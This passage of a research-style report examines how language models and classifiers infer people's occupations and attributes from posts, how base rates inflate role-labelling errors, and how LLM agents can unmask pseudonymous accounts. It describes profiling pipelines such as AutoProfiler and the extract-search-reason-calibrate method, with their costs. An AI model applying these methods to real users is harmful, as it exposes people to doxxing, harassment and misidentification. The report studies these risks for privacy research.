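| BART, trained on 20% of the labelled data | 70.1 | 63.1 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| Trained classifier using word counts | 55.8 | 49.6 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained classifier using clusters of related words | 22.1 | 29.3 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| Classifier using people, places and things named in tweets | 27.4 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 5.6 |

Gemini did best at both levels. Llama 3.2, which the researchers ran on their own computers, scored 2.6% on the 38 groups, the same as picking groups at random. Language models therefore range from fairly good to useless at this task.

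After training on a small set of examples, BART, a much smaller language model from 2019, was more accurate than GPT-4o on the 18 groups. However, its weighted F1 was lower, and it did worse than GPT-4o on the 38 groups. Most of the trained methods' accuracies are exact multiples of 1/77, so the test set probably had only 77 people. In that case, a gap of two or three points is too small to be meaningful, and the results suggest that a model trained on a few dozen labelled accounts can still be about as accurate as GPT-4o on broad categories.

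Some errors arise because the categories overlap. The 18 groups include both "management occupations" and "management, business, and financial occupations", and the 38 include both "media and communication occupations" and "media and communication workers", so a model can choose a sensible label and still be marked wrong. With 38 groups, the most frequent errors were labeling entertainers as media workers and vice versa, though some accounts, such as that of a comedian with a podcast, could reasonably be either.

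Each model gave a different answer for one person, who had tweeted "I am an internationally Certified Emergency Manager". Gemini chose "other protective service workers", which matched the researchers' label. GPT-4o put the person among counsellors and social workers, and DeepSeek among firefighters. Llama answered "Public Service", which wasn't on the list. Davoudi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's error came from hashtags about self-care and DeepSeek's from tweets about dangerous weather. This is speculation, because the researchers had instructed the models not to explain their answers.

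The person had stated the job outright, but three models assigned it to the wrong group. The researchers' label is also debatable, because the official classification lists emergency management directors under management.

A correct occupational label may also be less informative than a role label. The official classification groups reporters and public relations specialists together as media and communication workers, so Slack Water's owner would get the same label whether the copy due at six was for a newspaper or for the council's press office.

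Two features of the study probably raised the scores. It used verified users with long bios, who tend to be public figures who tweet about their work, and its tweets were posted years before the models' training cutoff in late 2023. The training data may therefore include information about some of these people, or even these tweets.

GPT-4 scored similarly on the occupations of Reddit users, who are closer to ordinary people. Staab and colleagues asked it to name each user's occupation without a list to choose from, and its first guess was correct for 53 of 74 people (71.6%). With so few people, chance alone could move the figure by about ten points either way.

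### From one label to a whole profile

Besides occupation, that study covered age, sex, education, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016, from forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes. They prompted the model to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step and give its three best guesses for each attribute.

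In one example, a commenter complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because hook turns are particularly common there. A role classifier trained on labelled accounts could learn this connection only if its training data included enough drivers from Melbourne.

GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and birthplace (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The researchers made the answer key by reading the comments and judging the attributes themselves, so these figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, who could also be wrong. When two of the readers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on about 90% of the attributes they were fairly sure of.

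Two people took a week, or 112 hours of combined work, to do the task by hand. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes, running eight requests at a time. At $20 an hour, the human labour would have cost about $2,250, more than a hundred times GPT-4's bill. The accuracy figures are for a model that is now obsolete, but the drop in cost remains the study's most important result. Investigators could always profile one person this way, and the lower cost made it affordable in 2023 to profile everyone in a forum.

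*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list of attributes. Its system, AutoProfiler, divides the job among four agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions and tools. One agent plans the next step, another downloads ten posts or comments at a time, a third extracts personal facts from them, and the fourth merges the facts into the profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left. Every fact comes with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

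AutoProfiler inferred about 86 attributes per user for 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each in the first five months of 2024. More than half of the attributes were sensitive facts, such as health problems or family troubles, that would not identify anyone by themselves. In one example, someone choosing a car worried about fitting into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car, which hinted at the person's height. For Twitter accounts, which had fewer posts, each profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59.

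Two of the researchers checked 1,000 randomly chosen attributes from the Reddit profiles and counted one as correct only if both agreed. Every attribute with a confidence score of 4 or 5 passed, and those made up 98% of the total. But the judges had no independent information about the users, so they could only decide whether an attribute followed from the posts, not whether it was true. If a user lied about being a surgeon, AutoProfiler would list that as their occupation and both judges would mark it correct.

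The test on 120 academics who tweet under their own names is more informative, because the researchers could check the profiles against the academics' homepages. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler got 88% of the attributes right for privacy researchers and 90% for PhD students. At those rates, a profile of 86 attributes would contain roughly nine or ten errors. These look the same as the correct entries, so a reader is likely to believe them all.

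Du and colleagues also examined how far such a profile narrows the search for a person's name. They chose the ten Reddit users whose attributes seemed most identifying and entered those attributes into LinkedIn's search filters, which left between one and five LinkedIn profiles for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single profile, whose age and language also matched.

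The researchers had no contact with the users, so nobody confirmed that any of these profiles belonged to the right person. A user without a LinkedIn account could still match one or two strangers' profiles. The ten were also the easiest cases. When the researchers picked users at random, the filters left about 88 candidates for users with fewer than 300 comments and 10 for users with more than 800.

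AutoProfiler's four agents are probably unnecessary. Du and colleagues found that, on a set of invented users, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 got 95.4% of occupations right, compared with 73.9% for Staab and colleagues' single prompt. But *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-4o and a scoring rule that accepted some less specific answers. Over all eight attributes, the single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%.

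Khan and colleagues then tried both methods on the comments of 208 real Reddit users, this time guessing only age and sex. AutoProfiler finished 144 of them, and most of the users it failed on had very long comment histories. Among the 143 users for whom every method gave an answer, the single prompt was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. Someone who pastes text into a chatbot may therefore do as well as someone who builds an elaborate system.

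### Did the model infer the fact or just read it?

If someone writes "I'm a nurse" and the model answers "nurse", it has repeated a stated fact rather than inferred one. The distinction matters for privacy because people can choose not to state their job but may not notice the clues that imply it. To test inference, Beller and colleagues removed the tweets in which people stated their role in a 2014 study. The recent tests on real accounts rarely do this for occupation.

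*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* does not try to separate reading from inference, because it aimed to sort people by what their descriptions already say. Davoudi and colleagues hid the descriptions but kept tweets such as the emergency manager's, so their 78.3% reflects both reading and inference, in unknown proportions.

Staab and colleagues rated how hard each attribute was to infer, from 1, for a fact stated explicitly, to 5, for one that took both a web search and considerable effort. Of the 79 occupations they found, 45 were stated explicitly, 27 followed easily from the text, and only seven took real thought. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could work out an unstated job, although readers often cite it as proof that language models can infer almost anything.

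The evidence is much better for location, where 107 of 251 labels required some thought or a web search. GPT-4's accuracy fell only modestly as the clues became less direct. Across location, age, occupation, birthplace and income, it correctly identified about 85% of explicit facts and 78% of facts at level 3, which took some thought. At level 5 it identified about 69%, but there were only 13 such facts.

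AutoProfiler scored 95.4% for occupation on comments with the explicit clues removed, so the score does measure inference. But language models wrote those comments after being told to play a person with a particular job. A model playing a teacher will probably include more hints about teaching than a real teacher would, and another model may find those hints easy to recognise.

Khan and colleagues have the strongest evidence from real people, although it covers only age and sex. Their system, GraphProfiler, was still 84.6% accurate after they filtered out comments in which users directly disclosed their age or sex. It turns a person's comments into a network of facts, each linked to the comment it came from, so that an analyst can trace a guess back to them.

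GraphProfiler cited only about 3% of a typical user's comments. From those comments alone, a model guessed correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen comments. A user's full history reveals considerably more than these comments do, but knowing which ones were cited could help people decide which posts to edit or delete.

By this standard, identifying Slack Water as a reporter takes real but easy inference, because "copy due at six" and "my first byline" come close to naming the job. A more careful reporter who tweeted only about tides and the swing bridge would be a much better test of what a model can infer, but few such people appear in any of these studies.

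### Newer models

Tests of occupation guessing have used older models. Davoudi and colleagues published theirs in April 2026 but used only models from 2024. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much prompted classification has improved since 2024. In that study, 72 models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, and whether a human or an AI had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, which was also in the occupation test, got both answers right for 27% of 860 documents, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91%.

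Current language models could tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text as well as Pangram, a commercial detector trained for this task. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with Pangram's standard price of $376. The best models could also often name a text's human author.

Spotting AI writing is a different task from guessing a job, so these gains may not fully carry over. Still, a current model would probably score well above the 2024 models on occupation. Better models won't help where two categories overlap or where the posts contain no clue, and nobody has established how many accounts have posts without clues.

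Tests are scarce partly because few privacy researchers work on the problem. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only 5.8% of them, or about 77 papers, dealt with inferring personal attributes from indirect clues, while 48.4% dealt with models leaking their training data. The 77 papers include work on finding where a photograph was taken, and many concern technology older than today's language models.

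Mireshghallah and Li sorted the papers by prompting GPT-4.1 with descriptions of the categories. Its answers matched a human check on 96% of a sample of 50. An error rate of a few per cent could noticeably change a share as small as 5.8%, but it could not explain the difference between 5.8% and 48.4%.

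## How often are role labels wrong, and who is mislabelled?

Huang and Carley's best model gave the wrong role to about one account in twelve in their own test. Reporters are rare on Twitter as a whole, so most of the accounts the model labels "news reporter" there would probably not belong to reporters. Celebrities who say little about their work and people who write in less common languages are especially likely to be mislabelled.

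### The reporter label in the test

Huang and Carley published a confusion matrix, a table that compares each test account's true role with the label the model chose. This is the part that concerns reporters:

| True role | Test accounts | Accounts the model called "news reporter" | Reporters the model put in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular user | 568 | 4 | 1 |
| News media | 97 | 1 | 0 |
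| Government official | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Celebrity | 75 | 0 | 1 |
| Sport | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Company | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| News reporter | 39 | 37 | 37 |

The model found 37 of the 39 reporters, a recall of 95%. It labelled 42 accounts as reporters, so its precision was 88%. Of the five accounts it wrongly labelled as reporters, four were regular users and one was a news outlet.

The model correctly labelled 79 of 81 government officials but only 55 of 75 celebrities. It labelled 15 of the other 20 celebrities as regular users.

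### When reporters are rare

Calling 4 of 568 regular users reporters is an error rate of only 0.7%. But reporters made up 3.9% of the test accounts, and their share of all accounts is surely much smaller. Suppose that someone runs the model on a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to reporters and the rest to regular users. With the same error rates:

reporters found = 1,000 × 37/39 ≈ 949

regular users called reporters = 999,000 × 4/568 ≈ 7,035

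precision = 949 / (949 + 7,035) ≈ 12%

The model would still find 95% of the reporters, but about seven of every eight accounts on its list would belong to someone else.

The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption. The same researchers' coronavirus study gives 1.2%, but that figure includes false alarms, and a major news story probably attracts more reporters than usual. The error rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four mislabelled accounts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.8%. At the assumed base rate, precision would then range from about a third down to 5%. The next table gives the precision for several combinations of base rate and error rate.

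| Reporters per million accounts | 0.2% of regular users mislabelled | 0.7% mislabelled | 1.8% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 12% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 58% | 35% |
| 50,000 | 96% | 88% | 74% |

If 1,000 in every million users were reporters and recall stayed the same, the model would have to mislabel no more than about one in 9,500 regular users to reach 90% precision. Confirming such a low error rate would take a test on roughly 28,000 regular users with no errors, about fifty times as many users as Huang and Carley had.

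A cautious user could accept the label only when the model gives it a very high probability. That should remove many accounts wrongly labelled as reporters, but it would also lose some real reporters and wouldn't catch every mistake. Huang and Carley found that the model was sometimes highly confident when it confused celebrities and regular users. The same arithmetic applies to a language model prompted for labels.

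### Who would notice?

A journalist looking for a colleague in Slack Water's town would lose a minute on each wrong label. After opening a few of the accounts and seeing that most belong to people who only comment on the news, she would stop trusting the list.

An analyst who only counted the labels would probably not notice the errors. The software would label 7,984 of a million accounts as reporters, or 0.8%, which sounds reasonable. If the analyst then measured how often "reporters" share a false story, the result would mostly describe regular users mislabelled as reporters. A trial on a few hundred accounts that included many reporters would not reveal the problem either, because precision there would be close to 88%.

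Both situations have arisen in research on bots, which are automated accounts. Many of these studies used Botometer, a tool that scores how much a Twitter account resembles a bot. It is analogous to a role classifier here because researchers also applied it to large populations in which the class they wanted was rare. The analogy is limited, however. Botometer draws on more than 1,000 features, including retweet networks and account metadata, rather than on content alone, so its error rates don't show how often role classifiers fail.

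Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. They either knew which accounts were bots or relied on earlier researchers' judgement, and they resampled the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots, a share estimated in earlier work. At a score threshold from a published study, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots belonged to humans, and it missed about 80% of the bots. In a set that combined German politicians with bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

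The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of quality, doesn't show this problem. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of bots. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser changed the mix of accounts, AUC stayed at 0.85 while precision fell. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for a later version of Botometer. It acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes, but still counts every account above a threshold as a bot.

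Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated a study that had estimated that 9.9% of German political parties' followers were bots in 2017. Using the same threshold in 2019, they got 51.8%, an increase large enough to cast doubt on the method. They then checked 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once.

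Gallwitz and Kreil also checked a set of bot labels that looked much more believable, and judged most of the accounts to be human. The labels came from a study of tweets about vaccines, which had counted 3.8% of some five million accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 accounts from the list the study's researchers shared, but 11 had since disappeared. They judged 116 of the rest to be human, and the other five used harmless automation, such as a feed of science jobs. A skilfully disguised bot might have fooled them, and the missing accounts may have included real bots. But even if all 11 were bots, 88% of the sample would still be human.

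Checking accounts by hand can reveal labelling errors before they do damage. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of the debate over masks in which Botometer flagged 29 users as bots. The researchers checked 500 users by hand and found no bots, so they ignored Botometer's results. Anyone who plans to use a list of 8,000 supposed reporters can similarly draw 100 accounts at random and read them. This takes an afternoon and would leave no doubt about the problem if only 12% of the list were really reporters.

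### Why the model gets people wrong

Some people post nothing that points to their role. One celebrity in the test had written only "A Virgo" in the description, and the model labelled the account a regular user. Huang and Carley suggest that follower counts or network connections might help. A person reading only the same text would probably make the same mistake, so a better language model might not help much.

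Professionals who post about their private lives can also be mislabelled. If Slack Water's owner stopped mentioning deadlines and tweeted only about tides and coffee, "regular user" would be the natural label. The model mislabelled only one reporter in the test as a regular user, but it might mislabel more of those whose accounts aren't listed on official websites. Regular users can write like professionals, too. Someone who tweets about the votes at every council meeting may use much the same words as a reporter covering the meetings.

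Language is another source of error. The model failed on some rare languages even after pretraining on more than half a million accounts. English-speaking users may never notice, because a few dozen accounts in other languages would hardly affect the overall accuracy. Botometer also did worse outside English. Its AUC was 0.93 for US politicians and bots, but about 0.76 for German politicians and German bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used a score meant to be independent of language, so unfamiliar words can't be the whole explanation. Most of the politicians Botometer wrongly flagged were inactive.

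Labels also go out of date. Huang and Carley warn that a model in continuous use would need to keep learning because content on Twitter changes quickly. Before 2020, a tweet about a health ministry's briefing probably suggested an official or a reporter. A few months into the pandemic, the same kind of tweet could have come from anyone. A label can also become outdated when someone changes jobs but keeps tweeting the same way.

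An account's label can change even when the account stays active in the same role. The Botometer scores of 7.4% of the German politicians crossed the threshold mentioned above during the three months, compared with 0.6% of the US politicians, so a list of accounts labelled as bots on one day would have differed from a list made a week later. Role classifiers that use only the latest twenty tweets could well have the same problem, but Huang and Carley collected each account's tweets only once.

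### Accounts that pose as news outlets

A content-only classifier cannot check whether an account is what it claims to be, and some people exploit that. Swed, Dassanayaka and Volchenkov (2024), in *Keeping it Authentic*, studied 2,832 English-language Twitter accounts that investigators had tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American personas around the 2016 US election. They classed 136 as posing as news outlets, by reading the account descriptions or, where the dataset had masked the descriptions, by using hashtags and software.

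One account called itself "Kansas City Daily News" and promised "Local news, sports, business, politics, entertainment, travel and opinion for Kansas". A classifier trained on real outlets would almost certainly label it "news media". That label correctly describes how the account presents itself but is wrong about who runs it, which is what a disinformation researcher needs to know.

Observing such an account for longer wouldn't necessarily expose it, because more tweets would mostly give the classifier more evidence for the false role. Swed and colleagues argue that the operators had to stay in character, since an account posing as a local paper would lose credibility if it suddenly posted about a break-up. They cite an earlier estimate that more than half of the network's activity consisted of harmless posts that served only to make the accounts look genuine.

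Their own software used patterns of activity, such as the number of replies, instead of the text alone. On test accounts, 94% of the accounts it labelled as fake news outlets were labelled correctly, and it found 82% of the fake news outlets. However, every account in the data was already known to be fake. The software could distinguish fake newspapers from fake voters, but the researchers didn't test whether it could distinguish them from real newspapers. Huang and Carley's test doesn't show whether software can do this either, because its news outlets came from official sources and so probably included no impostors.

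### When human labellers disagree

All these error rates depend on the assumption that each account has one correct role. Huang and Carley dropped the accounts on which their two labellers disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary accounts is probably higher than one in twelve, though it is impossible to tell from the study how much higher.

*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022) handled disagreement differently. Two people sorted accounts into 16 categories, including separate ones for media outlets, journalists and accounts with some link to media. When they disagreed, two more people labelled the account, and it received a category only if three of the four agreed. The researchers excluded accounts that were still in dispute, so this method keeps some of the difficult cases but again discards the hardest.

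*Who shapes crisis communication on Twitter* (2021), a study of influential German-language accounts during the pandemic, used three labellers to sort accounts into 11 categories. If someone fitted more than one category, the labellers chose the one that matched most of the person's tweets. Under that rule, a doctor who tweets mainly about football could count as a private person, and a classifier that labelled the account "health professional" would be marked wrong despite identifying the doctor's job correctly. The labellers also looked people up elsewhere online, so some of their labels depended on information that isn't available to software that analyses only the content of posts.

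Gligorić and colleagues put journalists and the outlets that employ them in the same news category, and told labellers to tick every category that applied. Slack Water's owner would share that category with the BBC, whereas Huang and Carley's scheme would separate them. Huang and Carley's model classified one news outlet as a reporter, which would not count as an error under the broader category. A difference of a few points between two published accuracy figures may therefore come from the categories rather than the software.

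### Verification as a label

Huang and Carley avoided these disputes in their larger dataset by relying on Twitter's blue check mark, which was reasonable in 2018. According to *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), Twitter at the time gave the check mark only to accounts it considered active, notable and authentic, and required owners to prove their identity, for example with a photo of a driving licence.

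The badge was an imperfect label even then. It didn't distinguish senators from singers, and many public figures had no badge, so the "unverified" class included some of the people the model was supposed to identify. With over half a million accounts, these labelling errors matter less, because the model can still learn the general difference between the two groups.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, users in the United States could get the check mark for $8 a month without proving who they were. Xiao and colleagues compared the status of 2.85 million accounts before and after the change. Accounts that posted conservative political content, praised Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a badge. A classifier trained on the new check marks would learn to treat talk of cryptocurrency as a sign of a public figure. It might still look very accurate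 when tested on those check marks, because they now identify people who pay for a subscription.

People made the same mistake in Xiao and colleagues' January 2023 survey of 299 US adults, where more than half wrongly believed that the blue check still required proof of identity. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) blame the design, because X changed what the badge meant but not how it looked.

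The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because users could buy the check mark without any verification by X (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X is still contesting the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*), but it now describes badge holders as "premium" rather than "verified" users (AFP, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*). The badge now identifies subscribers. Researchers can still train models on check marks from 2018, but the language in their training data would also date from 2018.

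### What a wrong label can cost

The best-documented damage is to research. Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that the vaccine study counted about 190,000 human accounts as bots. Their sample of these accounts included a paediatrician in California, a former director at the World Health Organization and an economist at the RAND Corporation, all tweeting under their real names. In 2019 tests, Botometer also flagged 17.7% of a set of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil show that these people were mislabelled, but they don't report that anyone lost an account, a job or an audience because of it.

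A false sign of identity may also have cost one company a lot of money. In November 2022, someone bought a blue check for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, and by then the company's market value had dropped by billions of dollars. Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much of the drop the tweet caused. This was deliberate impersonation rather than a classifier's mistake, and the victim was a company.

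Harm to individuals from a wrong role label is so far mostly conjecture, but it is plausible. If a government office opened a file on every account labelled "news reporter" in the million-account example, it would hold files on about seven regular users for each reporter. People who wanted to harass journalists could use the same list. An analyst might also give the label to a language model as a starting point for finding the account owner's name, and a wrong label could then lead to the wrong person. Someone with a wrong label would probably never find out, so they couldn't ask for a correction.

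Missed labels could also do harm. If a platform used software to identify reporters and give them extra protection against impersonators, reporters who post mainly about their private lives would go without it. For someone in Slack Water's position, however, "regular user" might be the safest label, because a correct one could help expose a job and a name that the owner wants to keep private.

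## Can posts alone reveal who is behind an account?

Posts alone can narrow an account's possible owners from millions to a handful, but they rarely reveal the name, which has to come from another source, such as a staff page, an account the owner runs under a legal name, or a language model's memory of the owner's other writing. Studies published in 2026 show that software can both narrow the list and find the name for a few dollars when someone has written a lot in public, but it usually fails when they have written little.

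### How a role label narrows a search

Suppose someone wants to unmask a pseudonymous account and believes its owner also has an account under a legal name, among 100 million others. The posts suggest the owner is a reporter in a particular city who covers the courts. The shares in this table are invented.

| Clue | Share that fits | Accounts left | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100,000,000 | – |
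| Reporter | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 |
| City | 1 in 200 | 500 | 7.6 |
| Beat | 1 in 50 | 10 | 5.6 |

The last column shows how much each clue narrows the search, in bits. A clue that fits a share *p* of the accounts gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, and each bit halves the number of possible accounts. Picking one account out of 100 million takes 26.6 bits, and these clues give about 23.

A rare label narrows the list of possible accounts far more than a common one. Huang and Carley's software labelled 96.4% of English-speaking users in their pandemic study as regular users. That label provides about 0.05 bits of information and would leave 96 million accounts on the list.

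Multiplying the shares assumes that the clues are independent. Reporters would have to be spread across cities in the same proportions as everyone else, and the same share of reporters in every city would have to cover the courts. Real clues are often linked. If a capital has 5% of a country's reporters and a fifth of them cover national politics, a search for a political reporter there would leave 1,000 candidates instead of 10. Linked clues can also leave fewer candidates than expected, since an inland city might have only one shipping correspondent. The calculation stays correct if the searcher measures each share among the accounts still on the list, but few searchers have those figures.

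Filtering fails when any guess is wrong, because a wrong guess removes the true owner from the list. If each of the three guesses is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the owner is on the final list in about 73% (0.9³) of searches. In the other 27% or so, the searcher gets about ten names that look just as plausible, but none is the owner's.

Errors in labelling the other accounts make the list longer. At the error rates of Huang and Carley's model, the final list would have about 80 accounts instead of ten, if the mislabelled accounts passed the city and beat filters as often as the real ones.

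Even so, a few ordinary facts can single out most people. Lermen and colleagues cite the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together are unique for 87% of the US population. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, so in a postcode with 10,000 residents, most people share their combination with no one else.

People interviewed for *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) in mainland China, described a similar process that drew on much more than text. Profile details and the location tags that Chinese platforms display narrowed the search but didn't identify anyone on their own. One interviewee's harassers worked out a school and a real name from photos, then somehow obtained a phone number. Interviewees thought that China's rules on real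 names and phone registration made such details easier to connect, and many suspected that the most sensitive information came from grey-market data sellers.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

A less brittle method compares whole profiles, so one wrong guess lowers the true owner's ranking instead of eliminating them. Lermen and colleagues used language models to build such a method, with four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. They modelled it on an older attack by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The older attack needed data arranged in columns, such as titles and scores, whereas the new one works on ordinary posts.

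In their main test, the researchers started from a known person and looked for that person's pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000 active accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The owners had linked to LinkedIn in their Hacker News bios, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

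In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's comments, submitted stories and bio, and summarises what they reveal about the owner in a short biography. It also summarises the jobs and education on each LinkedIn profile. For Slack Water, the summary might describe a local newspaper reporter who covers the council in a port town and published their first article ten years ago.

In the search stage, software converts every summary into an embedding, a list of numbers like the ones Huang and Carley's classifier uses for words. Summaries that describe similar lives get similar numbers. The software compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

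similarity = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Comparing the lists takes little computation, so the software can rank all 89,000 accounts against one LinkedIn profile and keep the top 100. If the summary mistakenly called Slack Water's owner a press officer, the right account would probably rank lower but might well stay in the top 100.

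The right account is often on this shortlist but not ranked first, so in the reason stage a language model reads the 100 summaries and picks the most likely match, or none. A more capable model then checks only that pair, which keeps the cost down. In an example the researchers invented, a model matches two sets of film comments because both praise the same actor, the same rooftop scene and its neon lights. The three together are probably not a coincidence, although any one of them could be.

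Finally, the model that checked the pair gives a confidence score, and the calibrate stage sets the minimum score the system needs to make a guess. Raising this threshold results in fewer names and fewer mistakes. The table shows the percentage of the 987 people whose accounts the system found, at two levels of precision. "Reasoning effort" is the amount of computation the model uses before answering.

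| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix attack, adapted | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Search stage alone | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0 | 36.0 |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2 | 45.1 |

At the strictest setting, the full method found about 445 accounts and made four or five mistakes. The older attack's 0.1% is far lower, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because that attack was never meant for free text. To use it, the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no facts, such as cities, employers and programming languages. The search stage is a more informative comparison. Embeddings alone found 4.4% of the accounts at 99% precision, so most of the gain came from having a language model read the candidates and rate its own certainty.

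Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Nobody has tested those larger numbers, and a straight-line extrapolation that far beyond the data could easily be wrong.

### From an account to a name

The researchers also tried going from an account to its owner, which is the direction that most owners of pseudonymous accounts worry about. They described each account to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own next steps, and asked it who the owner was. The 338 accounts in this test also came from Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn. The descriptions left out names, handles and personal web addresses but kept employers, demographic details and interests.

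The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for most of the rest. This means 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. In two small sets of Reddit users, the agent identified a smaller share of the account owners, between 25% and 52%, with precision between 72% and 90%.

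One test involved people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about how they used AI, and the agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. It named 11. The researchers judged that nine of the names were correct and two contradicted the transcript, but nobody could confirm the nine. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because a description of a project may lead to a published paper with the author's name on it.

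Few other jobs leave such a trail, but Slack Water's does, in the newspaper's archive.

### Why the test accounts were easy

Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The profiles came from people who linked to LinkedIn in their bios and so weren't trying to hide. Over several years, these people may well have mentioned an employer, an old university and a side project, and those clues remained after the researchers deleted the name and the link. Someone who chose a pseudonym to criticise an employer would probably have left out many such clues from the start.

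Everyone in the test also had a LinkedIn profile to find. Real targets may have no public profile at all, and this lowers precision even if the agent becomes no more careless. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, although recall may not. Suppose they are right and the agent names the wrong person for 7.4% of accounts, as it did in the test. Now give it 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 have owners it could possibly find:

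correct names = 100 × 67% = 67

wrong names = 1,000 × 7.4% = 74

precision = 67 / (67 + 74) ≈ 48%

The base rate matters here, as it does for role labels. An agent might decline to answer more often when there is nobody to find, which would raise precision.

A harder test removed nearly all the personal clues, leaving only opinions about films for the software to use. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as those for horror films. They treated each person's activity in the main forum as one account and their activity in the smaller forums as another. The software matched 8.5% of the pairs at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%.

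At 90% precision, the method matched only 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who discusses a single hobby on two accounts is therefore fairly well protected at first, but loses that protection by posting more. A real searcher would also read everything else on the accounts, so 2.8% is probably too low for people who also post about their lives.

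In another test, the researchers split users' comment histories in two and discarded a year of comments in the middle, to imitate someone who abandons an account and later opens another. The software had to match 5,000 older halves with the right newer ones among 10,000 candidates, and it matched about a third of them at 99% precision. The researchers calibrated confidence in the matches by having a model compare them two at a time and rank them all, which only works when the searcher has many targets at once. Both halves came from the same account, however, whereas a person who opens a new account to escape attention will often change subjects.

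Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. Their evidence is strong for people who write freely about their work and have a professional profile elsewhere, but much weaker for people who keep their pseudonymous accounts separate from their professional identities. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, made a narrower claim to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, saying that people who rely on nobody spending hours or days investigating them can no longer do so. According to the article, the people identified in the study were not trying hard to protect their privacy.

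### Naming an author from a single text

All these methods need something to search. Desai and colleagues instead asked language models to name the human author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The models could rely only on what they had learned in training.

Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews of research papers from ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had ethics approval to study the reviews. He ran this test alone and did not share the texts with his colleagues.

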